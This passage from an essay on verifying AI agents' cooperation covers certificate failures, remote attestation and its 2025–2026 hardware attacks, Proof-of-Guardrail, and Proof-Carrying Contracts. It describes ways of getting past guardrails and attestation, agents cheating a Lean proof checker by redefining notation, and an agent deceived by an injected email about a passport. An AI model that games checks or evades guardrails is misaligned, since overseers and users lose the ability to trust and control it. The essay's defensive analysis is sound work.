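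B's owner could attach the credential to an agent card as an A2A extension. The specification lets an agent mark an extension as required, in which case clients must understand and comply with it. If B required this extension, it would turn away every client that does not recognize cooperation schemes. If the extension were optional, those clients could ignore it, but they would get no information from it.

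Even when these properties are published, A can't use them without code that connects the digest of *s* to a reason for cooperating, such as the theorem in step 5 of the proof above. Sporny and colleagues note that highly secure systems may refuse all extensions, and an agent that risks −1 on a misunderstanding has some reason to be equally strict.

### A stolen certifier: DigiNotar

Certificates have protected websites since the 1990s, so their failures are well documented. When a browser connects to a website, the site shows a certificate in which a *certificate authority* states that a certain key belongs to that site. In 2011, browsers trusted every authority on their list to certify any website. One of these authorities was DigiNotar, a Dutch company that also issued certificates for the Dutch government.

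An attacker broke into DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and began issuing false certificates on 10 July. The company noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it did not warn the public or the browser makers, and it missed a certificate that covered all of Google's sites. That certificate was discovered on 28 August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had its own list of the keys that Google's sites used. DigiNotar revoked it the next day, 50 days after the attacker had issued it.

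In *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach*, the security firm Fox-IT (2011) reported that it had identified 531 false certificates. Whoever held the one for Google could pose as Google and read people's email. About 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered it. Fox-IT found that a single weak password gave access to all the servers that issued certificates, and that the servers had no antivirus software.

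The signatures were mathematically valid, so every browser that followed the seven steps accepted them. Revoking certificates one by one was not enough, because nobody could be sure the list of false ones was complete. Browser makers therefore stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, which also invalidated its honest customers' certificates. The company was bankrupt by the end of September.

A would face the same choice if somebody stole C's key. While A keeps trusting C, the thief can certify as many defectors as they like. If A drops C, A gets 0 instead of 2 from each of C's honest holders until they find another certifier. Alkhraishi and colleagues describe a new W3C specification that could make this choice easier. Issuers publish an indexed list of short fingerprints of the credentials they have issued, which gives verifiers a second check if a signing key later becomes unsafe. A thief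 who has only the key can sign a new credential but cannot add it to the published list. An attacker who controls the certifier's servers, as DigiNotar's attacker did, might be able to do both.

### Public logs

In response to such attacks, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) proposed in *Certificate Transparency* that authorities submit every certificate to public, append-only logs. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack evidence of logging.

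A log's operator computes a digest of each certificate, then a digest of each pair of digests, and repeats the pairing until a single digest remains, which the operator signs. If anyone alters or removes an old certificate, the final digest changes. The operator can show that a certificate is in a log of a million by supplying only about 20 digests, one for each round of pairing. The operator can also show with a short list of digests that today's log contains all of yesterday's.

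The logs make it likely that somebody will notice a false certificate, but they don't prevent an authority from issuing one. If Chrome had enforced logging in 2011, the attacker would have had to publish the false Google certificate, or Chrome would have refused it. Google could then have found it within a day or so instead of after seven weeks, though the certificate would still have worked in the meantime. The logs also don't protect a site whose owner never reads them.

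A log of cooperation certificates would let B's owner spot a certificate that somebody else had obtained in B's name, just as Google could. It would be much less effective at exposing a defector that obtains a false certificate for its own program, because the certificate names only the defector, who won't complain. Somebody else would have to examine the program or report being cheated. The log would still give those people a record to examine, and the certifier couldn't later deny having signed.

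### Seals for sale

DigiNotar was the victim of a crime, but a certifier can also fail by selling certificates to whoever pays. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman (2009) compared websites that displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged sites for certifying their privacy practices, with other sites that an internet provider's customers visited. He judged the sites' trustworthiness by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service whose automated testers downloaded programs from each site to look for unwanted software and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived.

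By this measure, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference persisted when Edelman looked only at more complex commercial sites. Sites certified by BBBOnLine, a competing seal with stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than sites with no seal.

SiteAdvisor didn't test exactly what TRUSTe certified, since a site can follow its published privacy policy and still send a lot of spam. About 95% of the certified sites were fine, so a visitor who trusted the seal was usually safe, but choosing sites with a seal over sites without one slightly increased the visitor's risk.

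Edelman explains the result by *adverse selection*: untrustworthy sites have the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out. The same pattern appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a certificate persuades counterparts to cooperate in *k* matches, it is worth 2*k* to an honest owner and 3*k* to a defecting one, so raising the fee deters honest owners before it deters defectors. An issuer can separate the two with a measure that mainly burdens the dishonest, such as an examination that defectors tend to fail or a penalty for getting caught.

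A certifier funded by fees has little reason to impose either. It earns the fee when it approves an applicant and may lose a customer when it refuses. A wrong approval harms A, who isn't a customer. Applicants can also choose among certifiers, and will probably avoid the one with the most thorough examination. A certifier that cares about its reputation has a reason to be strict, but only if people can trace bad outcomes back to it.

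### What a forger earns

As calculated earlier, A averages 3*q* − 1 per match by accepting certificates, where *q* is the share of them that are true, so A gains only if *q* is above one third. Faster revocation raises *q*. Suppose there are *H* honest holders, *e* new forgers obtain certificates every day, and the certifier takes *T* days to revoke each forger's certificate. About *eT* forgers are then active at any time. If everyone plays equally often, *q* is *H*/(*H* + *eT*), which is above one third as long as *eT* is less than 2*H*. With 1,000 honest holders and 40 new forgers a day, the certifier has to revoke each forger's certificate within 50 days. If each forger plays ten times as many matches as an honest holder, the limit falls to 5 days.

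Keeping *q* just above one third makes A's average barely positive, so it is better to deter forgers. An honest holder gets 2 per match and a forger gets 3, so forging earns an extra 1 per match, or *k* over the *k* matches before revocation. The penalty for forging must therefore be larger than *k*, or larger than *k*/*d* if the certifier collects it only with probability *d*.

That is enough for an owner who could have had an honest certificate. Another owner may have a program that no certifier would honestly approve. Without a certificate this owner gets 0, so a forged one is worth the full 3*k*. For a forger that plays 100 matches a day, the smallest sufficient penalties, if the certifier always collects them, are:

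| Time until revocation or expiry | Matches (*k*) | Penalty if an honest certificate was available | Penalty if it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | over 100 | over 300 |
| 7 days | 700 | over 700 | over 2,100 |
| 50 days, as with the false Google certificate | 5,000 | over 5,000 | over 15,000 |
| 91 days, the lifetime of Sharif's sample passport | 9,100 | over 9,100 | over 27,300 |

The credential sketched above expires after a week, which limits *k* to 700 even if nobody notices the forgery, as long as the certifier examines the program properly before renewing.

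Losing the certificate can be a penalty in itself. Suppose an owner plans to play *N* matches, and A and everyone else refuse to deal with the owner after a revocation. An honest owner earns 2*N*, while a forger who goes undetected for *k* matches earns 3*k*, so forging earns more only if *k* is more than two thirds of *N*. At 100 matches a day for a year, the forger would have to go undetected for over 243 days. But this penalty works only if the exclusion follows the owner. Adding one comment to a program changes its digest, and a new key takes almost no effort to create, so an owner who can return under another name loses very little. An owner who is about to leave the market also has no future earnings to lose.

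The certifier can deal with both by requiring a deposit, which it returns if the certificate ends without a valid complaint. Honest owners lose only the use of their money for a while, but a forger loses the whole deposit.

Fast revocation does not always keep *k* low, because *k* counts matches rather than days. A forger that plays 5,000 counterparts at once has won all 5,000 matches before the first victim can complain. To prevent this, A and other verifiers could ask the certifier for confirmation before each match, and the certifier could stop confirming once the unsettled matches exceed what the deposit covers. A deposit of 3,000 would cover just under 1,000 unsettled matches by a forger that gains 3 in each. Certificates would then be less convenient, because A could no longer check them offline.

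### Making certifiers answer for mistakes

A forger with no honest alternative could offer a corrupt certifier almost 3 per match for its signature. If the certifier had to pay more than 3 for every match in which a holder defected on a cooperator, the bribe would not be worth taking. A payment of 1 to the victim would be enough to bring A back to 0, and A could then accept certificates without worrying about *q*.

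The victim shouldn't receive the full amount, however, because one owner might control both the certified program and its supposed victim. Mutual cooperation gives the two programs 4 in total. If one defects on the other, they get 3 − 1 = 2 plus the compensation, so staging a fraud is profitable whenever the compensation exceeds 2 and the owner has no deposit to lose. The certifier could pay the victim at most 2 and put the rest in a public fund. Somebody also has to establish who defected on whom, which requires records like those Mih proposes.

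Liability is worth no more than the certifier can pay, and DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of its breach becoming public. Penalties can also be too small to matter. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping its promised annual rechecks in more than 1,000 cases. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 per missed check, which may well be less than a careful check would have cost.

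Another remedy is to change who pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit. Because the experiment made all three changes at once, it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. But it is good evidence that auditors report more honestly under different incentives, and a registry of certifiers could copy all three changes.

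A can also require certificates from several certifiers. Suppose only 20% of applicants are honest, all of them pass, and each certifier wrongly approves half of the defectors. With one certificate, *q* is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, so A gains nothing by accepting it. If A requires two independent certificates, only a quarter of the defectors pass, *q* rises to one half, and A averages 0.5 per match. With three, *q* is two thirds and A averages 1. But honest owners have to pay for every examination. The benefit also shrinks if the certifiers all use the same tests or the same proof checker, because a defecting program that passes one examination will then probably pass them all.

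Browsers in 2011, by contrast, accepted a certificate from *any* authority on their list. If A accepts a certificate from any of 100 certifiers, and a defector has an independent 1% chance of fooling each one, the defector's chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

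## Showing that the declared program is the one running

In a tournament, the organiser runs the programs that owners submit, but nobody does this when two charities' donation systems interact over the internet. B's owner can send A the text of DupocBot with a valid proof and a certifier's signature, while a DefectBot on the owner's machine makes the actual choice. A then cooperates and gets −1, even though every statement it checked was true.

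A therefore needs evidence that B's action comes from the program in the certificate. *Remote attestation*, in which a distant machine's hardware signs a report of which software the machine loaded, provides part of that evidence.

### How remote attestation works

Many server processors can set aside a protected area, called an *enclave* or *trusted execution environment*, which the machine's other software should be unable to read or change. Suppose a certifier has signed the statement "the program with digest *d* honours scheme *s*". A can then check B as follows:

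1. B's owner loads the program into the protected area, and the processor computes its digest. Engineers call this digest the *measurement*.
2. A picks a fresh random number and sends it to B as a challenge.
3. B's program passes the number to the processor and asks for a report. The processor puts the measurement and the number into the report and signs it with a key that should never leave the hardware.
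4. A checks the signature and follows the chain of keys to the processor's maker, as it would for a certifier.
5. A checks that the report contains its number. A report that the owner had saved before switching to DefectBot would contain a different one.
6. A compares the measurement with *d*.

The program cannot misreport its own digest, because the processor computes the digest before the program starts. If B's owner changes one instruction, the computed digest no longer equals *d* and A defects.

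Even a harmless change breaks the match between a program and any certificate tied to its digest. Here the digest covers the finished machine code and everything the owner packaged with it, which may include an operating system, so a routine security update also breaks the match. The certifier also has to sign the digest of the finished package. If it examined only the source code, someone still has to show that this source produces exactly the package with digest *d*, which is easy only if compiling the same source twice gives identical files.

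### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied remote attestation to AI agents. A *guardrail* is a program that checks an agent's responses and actions and blocks those that break certain rules. A developer can advertise a guardrail without running it, and the agent's online users cannot tell. Developers could prove their honesty by publishing the whole agent, but they usually want to keep its instructions secret.

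The researchers therefore split the agent into a public wrapper, which contains the guardrail, and the developer's private agent. Every message to or from the private agent passes through the wrapper. The enclave loads and measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent as a secret input. For each response, the enclave signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a digest of the user's message and the response. The digest replaces the random challenge by tying the report to one exchange. The user can compute the measurement and the digest independently and compare them with the report.

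The test agent was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, with GPT-5.1 as its language model. It ran in an enclave from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and answered people on the messaging service Telegram. The researchers changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100, and the check caught every change. They also measured the delay with two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web:

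| Step | In the enclave (ms) | Without it (ms) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 | 421 | 30% |
| Agent's response in that test | 2,828 | 2,050 | 38% |
| Loki check | 20,408 | 15,964 | 28% |
| Agent's response in that test | 2,408 | 1,930 | 25% |
| Producing the report | 98 | – | – |
| Checking the report | 5 | – | – |

Individual timings varied widely, so the percentages are rough. The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that could run the agent. The difference is mostly because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment in memory. Over a 30-day month, the enclave machine costs $138 and the ordinary one about $7.50. The extra cost would be negligible for a charity that handles large donations, but it might exceed the profit of an agent that makes many tiny trades.

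Jin and colleagues stress that a valid report proves only that the guardrail ran, not that the agent is safe, because guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets harmful responses past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. The researchers suggest restricting the private agent to text instructions that the machine cannot execute as code.

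The language models were also outside the enclave. The agent sent every request to outside services, so the report covers which service the code contacts but not which model answered. Jin and colleagues let the user decide whether to trust those services. If B's choice came from such a service, A could verify every line of B's code and still not know what decides B's action.

### Attesting a cooperation module

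B's owner could use the same division. A small public module makes the choice, and the private agent only works out how to carry it out:

```
CooperationModule(private agent, counterpart, challenge):
    if the counterpart passes the published test for P:
        choice = cooperate
    otherwise:
        choice = defect
    let the private agent plan how to carry out the choice
    report = attestation of the counterpart's digest,
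             the challenge and the choice
    return the choice and the report
```

The private agent can be a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse. Unlike the negotiation routine discussed earlier, it does not influence the choice, so a proof or certificate only has to cover the module.

The report has to cover the counterpart and the challenge as well as the choice. In one version of Proof-of-Guardrail, the agent decides when to request a report, and the report leaves out the user's message. If the report here left out the counterpart and the challenge, B's owner could save one signed "cooperate" and show it to every counterpart.

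The private agent's plan creates a loophole like the one Jin and colleagues found. If the choice is to match a donation, the agent could schedule the payment for the year 2090. The module itself therefore has to limit the amount and the date. It could use a language model to check whether the plan counts as cooperation, but the owner could then search for uncooperative plans that the model accepts.

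An imperfect test for *P* can still make cooperating the better choice. Suppose the test is as accurate as Llama Guard 3 was on content, so it passes 89% of cooperators and 46% of defectors. A counterpart that cooperates then averages 3 × 0.89 − 1 = 1.67, while one that defects averages 3 × 0.46 = 1.38. But the test is public, so an owner might be able to rewrite a defecting program to pass more often. If its chance of passing rises from 46% to 56%, defecting averages 1.68, slightly more than cooperating.

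### What else can act for the owner

A report does not establish which machine A is connected to. An attacker can let A verify an honest machine and then divert the connection to a compromised one. *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection and found that none prevented this attack. The flaw affected real systems, including the one Meta uses for private processing in WhatsApp.

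Including B's choice in the report helps because a DefectBot on another machine cannot produce a signed "cooperate" itself. But the DefectBot can forward A's challenge to an honest copy of the module, pass on the signed answer, and then defect. Attestation is evidence that some code ran somewhere, but it cannot show that no other code acts for the same owner.

In Tennenholtz's disk-space example, B's attested module may open the disk as declared, but a second program that B's owner never declared may close it a minute later. A has then opened its own owner's disk and gets nothing in return.

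A partial remedy is to give the module exclusive control of whatever the agreement is about. For example, the module could create the key to a donation account inside the enclave and never release it. The owner's other programs then cannot touch that money, so A doesn't need to know how many of them exist. The owner may have other accounts, but A only needs to know that this one holds enough for the promised gift. The key would be lost if the machine broke, so the module needs a rule for passing it to a backup or a newer version. A has to check that rule too, because a bad rule could let DefectBot get the key.

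The measurement describes the program only as it was when the processor loaded it. After A's check, the owner can switch the machine off, or exploit a bug to take over the running program without changing the measurement. If B has promised to match every gift until 31 December, a report from November gives A no assurance about December. A can ask for a new report before each gift, but it cannot make the owner keep the machine running. Exclusive control helps here as well, because an owner who switches the machine off still cannot spend the money on anything else.

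### Looking for undeclared programs

A could also require B's owner to log everything B does and to open the log for inspection. An inspector reruns a random sample of the logged steps with the declared code and compares the results. Sampling reduces the amount of computation needed. The owner publishes a digest of the complete log before the inspector picks the sample, so the owner can't correct a false entry afterwards without being noticed.

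*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes using this method to check, for example, that a data centre runs only approved AI models. Devices on the network would capture evidence of the machines' work, and inspectors would rerun a sample of it on several kinds of trusted computer. Rerunning is useful only if the same input gives the same output. One commenter on the proposal reported that common software for running language models does this under fixed conditions.

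Sampling is unlikely to catch rare cheating. If B cheats once in 10,000 decisions and the inspector checks 100 of them, the chance of catching it is 1%. Cheating earns the owner one extra point, so the penalty has to exceed 100 points to deter it. The inspection also happens after A has lost its point.

Even a complete and truthful log covers only the machines that keep it. Another commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that the scheme governs only enrolled computers, and that its restrictions strongly encourage people to do serious work on others.

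To rule out hidden work, A would have to know how much computing power B's owner has. A could then require B to use all the capacity that the declared program doesn't need. For example, if B's machine can do 1,000 units of work per second and the declared program needs 400, A sends puzzles that take up the other 600. One such puzzle is to find a text whose digest begins with 20 binary zeros, which takes B about a million attempts on average and which A can check with a single computation.

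This works only if A is right about B's speed. If B's owner has a chip that solves the puzzles ten times faster than A assumed, the puzzles take only 60 units and leave 540 free. Such chips exist, because Bitcoin mining involves solving puzzles of this kind. The owner could also forward the puzzles to a rented machine. If both sides agreed to use the same standard hardware, hidden speed would be less of a problem, but someone would have to inspect that hardware and make sure there is no more of it elsewhere. B would also have no capacity left to respond to an emergency. An owner might accept that for a few minutes during an important negotiation, or because A is much more powerful, but probably not routinely.

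The more basic difficulty is that DefectBot, a one-line program that returns "defect", needs almost no computing power, so it can run on whatever capacity A's estimate misses. Using up spare capacity might prevent an owner from secretly training a large model, because training takes an enormous amount of computation.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Remote attestation also depends on the hardware keeping its signing key secret and measuring the program accurately. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the protected modes of server processors, mainly Intel's SGX and newer TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP. All three attacks require physical access to the machine.

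| Attack | Reported cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Protection of data in SGX and SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of the key that signs SGX reports |
| TEE.fail | About $1,000 | The same guarantees on newer machines, including TDX |

Battering RAM needs only limited access to a server and leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. The university named maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to that access. WireTap harms A more directly. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers extracted the attestation key. With such a key, B's owner can sign a report that gives the measurement *d* for any program.

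The researchers did essentially this when they used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and received its secret data, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual. With TEE.fail, they forged a TDX report that contained a nonsensical measurement, and Intel's verification still gave it the highest trust level.

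The makers answered that they had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its responses to Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) and TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* still lists fixes from December 2025 for another physical attack that the company considered out of scope. But the 2025 attacks exploit the design of the memory encryption itself, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic as of 2026.

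Newer attacks have made forgery cheaper. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from $159 of parts that lets an attacker start a rogue program on TDX and obtain a valid report with a trusted program's measurement. Another attack, Fabricked, lets a malicious host forge AMD's reports without physical access (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*). Intel plans to drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX (Tom's Hardware, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*), but TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX.

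An attacker pays these prices once and can then cheat in every match. If one point of payoff is worth $1, then, as with forged certificates, an owner who could have had an honest certificate gains $1 per match. A $1,000 attack pays for itself after 1,000 matches, and a $159 attack after 159. Other owners gain $3 per match, so they need about 333 or 53 matches. If a point is worth $1,000, one match covers either attack. These figures leave out skill and labour, but the DDRop team has published its designs and firmware.

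### Trusting the machine's host

Cloud customers use enclaves to protect their programs from the company that runs the machine. A instead needs protection from B's owner, who has a reason to tamper with the program. If B's owner also owns the machine, they have unlimited physical access to it, so A should expect the attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

A therefore needs to know who has custody of the machine, which an ordinary TDX report doesn't show. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that a report from one of Google's protected machines looks the same as one from a machine in somebody's basement. AWS signs the reports for its own enclaves, so those reports do show that the program ran at AWS. Intel has published a method for other hosts to sign statements about the processors in their custody, but the tools for it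 were not yet available when the post appeared. Every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already required more than a valid report for admission or began to require it.

An attestation that relies on a host's signature is again a signed statement from a certifier. The host's job is easier than that of the certifiers in the previous section, because it has to guard a building, not understand cooperation schemes. B's owner pays the host, as it paid those certifiers, but a large cloud company that helped one customer cheat would risk far more business than that customer could offer. Jin and colleagues list the lack of a separate auditor as an advantage of their system, since the developer already relies on AWS. But A's owner also has to trust AWS, and may have no dealings with it.

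A government may also force the host to help break the protection. The US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to the post's author. These are demands for records that recipients may not reveal they received. The author speculates that similar demands to both the host and the chip maker could defeat the protection entirely.

A can rely less on a single host by requiring B's module to run at two and cooperating only if both hosts sign the choice "cooperate". If each host independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.25%. But running B's private agent at both hosts makes its secrets less safe, because they leak if either host is compromised, which has a probability of almost 10%. B's owner can avoid this added risk by sending only the public module to the second host, since the private agent doesn't affect the choice.

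None of this helps if B's owner is also the host. If A were dealing with Amazon's own purchasing agent, running in an AWS enclave, Amazon would be signing the report on its own agent, and A would have little more than Amazon's word for what that agent will do.

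## Checking each action instead of the agent

A can use a signature and an attestation to find out which neural network B runs, because the digest of a network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) identifies it. But A can't work out from the digest how the network will treat others, and no general method proves this from the weights either. Some researchers therefore propose checking each action instead of the agent. A separate system controls the money, documents or services at stake, and carries out only actions that come with a proof that they comply with an agreement.

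### Why a large neural network gets no policy certificate

A cooperation claim covers every counterpart with property *P*, and for a language model each counterpart's text is a different input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

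A verifier can avoid trying every possible input by analyzing the network's structure, much as one can prove things about DupocBot from its code. So far this works only for small networks. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), formal verifiers run out of time or give answers too loose to be useful on networks with more than roughly 10 million weights. That limit may have risen since, but the largest language models have about 100,000 times that many weights.

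Some verification of language models is practical. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that computes how likely a model's output is to satisfy a property, including the rare outputs that testing would miss. B's owner might use such a tool to prove that B cooperates with one counterpart at least 99% of the time. The proof would be useful to that counterpart, but it wouldn't cover how B treats others.

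### How Proof-Carrying Contracts work

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea of proof-carrying code to an agent's actions. Two parties sign a formal contract with a goal, usually a deadline, and clauses that must hold at every moment. The agent that does the work then runs inside the *Airlock*, a closed environment that holds whatever the contract places in its custody. The agent can affect the outside world only through the Airlock's tools, such as one that books hotels. Each tool comes with a model, a formal description of everything that might happen while the tool runs, including refusals, delays and changes that other people cause.

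Every use of a tool follows the same steps:

1. The Airlock shows the agent the part of the current state that the contract lets it see.
2. The agent chooses a tool and an input, and supplies a proof.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to establish, and checks it.
4. If the proof is valid, the Airlock runs the tool and returns the result. If not, nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

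The statement to prove is roughly this:

*In every state that fits what the agent sees and satisfies the clauses, the model allows at least one outcome of the call, and every state that the model allows during the call satisfies the clauses.*

If the statement didn't require at least one outcome, any call that the model doesn't cover would satisfy it automatically, just as DefectBot satisfies the claim that it cooperates with every program that has a certain property when no program has that property.

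The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, because an agent that wrote its own might choose something easier. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already cheated a system for submitting Lean proofs by redefining its notation, so that the required theorem looked unchanged but had become trivial to prove.

The world also changes while the agent is thinking, so the Airlock runs a control routine between calls that waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. Suppose an agent rents computers on a budget of €1,000. Its jobs cost up to €2 a minute and take up to 5 minutes to stop, and the control routine waits a minute at a time. Before each wait, the routine must check that the remaining budget covers one more minute plus the shutdown. Together these can cost €12, so the routine may wait again only if the bill is at most €988.

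### A trip under contract

The paper's main example is a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent. The contract has three clauses: total commitments stay within €2,000 including fees, the passport goes only to the consulate, and every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt to rate each one. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 in *escrow*, money set aside to pay the agency when the job is finished.

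The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for €260, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. This call could book a hotel without a qualifying rating, which would break a clause. The statement to prove is therefore false, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock stores the first answer.

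It then requests a rating for the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and asks to book the first night for €900. If the hotel refuses, nothing changes, and if it accepts, commitments rise from zero to €900. Both outcomes satisfy all three clauses. The agent can prove this by going through the cases, and the Airlock makes the booking.

Later, the agent reads an email that tells it to send the passport to a stranger's address. The agent is fooled and tries to, but the Airlock rejects this call too. It rejects both calls because their proofs fail, so it doesn't have to detect the fraud or the agency's conflict of interest.

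Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove that it has reached the goal. The Airlock then pays the agency €300 without asking the family, so the family can't withhold the money. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

Instead of demanding proofs, the parties could have written fixed rules about which calls to allow. A limit of €600 a night, for instance, would keep the trip within €2,000 but would forbid one night at €900 and two at €500, which cost €1,900 in total. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule based on the same information and models can allow a call that their statement forbids. If no procedure can decide that statement in every case, any safe rule that a program can always evaluate must reject some calls that an agent could have proved safe.

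### What the guarantee depends on

By the main theorem, the protection the parties wanted holds in the world from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent is and whatever calls and proofs it submits. If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will get anything done. An agent that never produces a valid proof breaks no clause, and the family gets its escrow back.

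The theorem has seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions. For each one, the parties can record who answers for it and what evidence supports it. The division below follows the paper's discussion, though it would vary between contracts:

| Assumption | What it requires | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements | The checker's design, and agreement between independent checkers |
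| Coverage | The models include everything that can happen during a call | Proofs about the tools, and services that keep to their specifications |
| Control | The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and the control routine keeps it there | A proof that the Airlock checks before starting |
| Execution | The Airlock runs the published procedure | Remote attestation and the security of the host |
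| Fidelity | The Airlock's records correctly describe the world | Payment providers, booking services and hotels, each for its own part |
| Adequacy | Keeping the clauses gives the parties the protection they wanted | The parties themselves |
| Isolation | The agent cannot affect anything the contract protects except through the tools | The Airlock's provider |

Fidelity depends on what each record means. A record that a hotel issued a confirmation stays true if the hotel cancels the booking the next day, but a record that the hotel is still holding the room becomes false. A contract that relies only on the confirmation could pay the agency in full and leave the family without a room.

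Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check what runs rather than who runs it. This is too optimistic given the recent attacks on remote attestation, because an agency that hosted the Airlock could forge the report and take the escrow. The parties are safer with a host that neither controls, which the paper also suggests.

Lean has checked the mathematics but not these connections to the world. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which presents another Lean-based scheme, makes the same distinction.

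### What nobody has measured

Ciliberto and colleagues have not tested whether people can write contracts that capture what they want. They describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Every call could satisfy the clauses and the trip would still be useless. They suggest that AI assistants could translate the parties' wishes into clauses and then look for bad outcomes that the clauses allow. The rating model is another weak point, since a hotel could write its description to get a high score.

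It is also unknown whether agents can find the proofs in time. Each proof refers to a particular view of the world and covers only a limited number of control steps after that view, so an agent that takes too long has to start again. The proofs in the travel example are one line each, and budgets and lists of approved recipients should rarely need much more, but harder clauses might. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading AI models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in writing formal proofs, but that only people with access to such models benefit and large proofs take a lot of computation. An owner with a weaker model might therefore sign a fair contract but fail to get safe actions approved.

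Ciliberto and colleagues say a proper evaluation would also measure total cost and count completed tasks as well as violations. If it counted only violations, an Airlock that rejected every call would get a perfect score.

### A wrapper for the stag hunt

Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, proposes a simpler arrangement for agents that can't read each other's code. Every agent goes through a shared wrapper and attests either "cooperate" or "defect", and the wrapper makes these attestations binding. The result applies to *stag hunts*. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) uses these payoffs:

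| Payoff to one player | Counterpart hunts stag | Counterpart hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Player hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

A player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma (3 instead of 2), but does better by cooperating in the stag hunt (4 instead of 3). The obstacle to cooperation in the stag hunt is uncertainty about what the other player will do. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance that the other joins in is above three quarters. Against a counterpart who picks at random, hunting stag earns 2 on average, while hunting hare earns 3.

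Doubt about whether everyone will cooperate grows with the size of the group. Suppose ten hunters must all take part to catch the stag, and each is 95% likely to do so. A hunter who goes for the stag will be joined by all nine others only 63% of the time, for an average payoff of about 2.5. So all ten may settle for hare, even though each is very probably willing to cooperate.

A binding rule can solve this by having everyone hunt stag if all attest "cooperate", and hunt hare otherwise. With two players, attesting "cooperate" earns 4 if the other does the same and 3 if not, while attesting "defect" always earns 3. Attesting "cooperate" is therefore *weakly dominant*: it is never worse and sometimes better. Ondras proved in Lean that the wrapper has this property in every two-player game with the stag hunt's order of payoffs, and in versions with any number of players.

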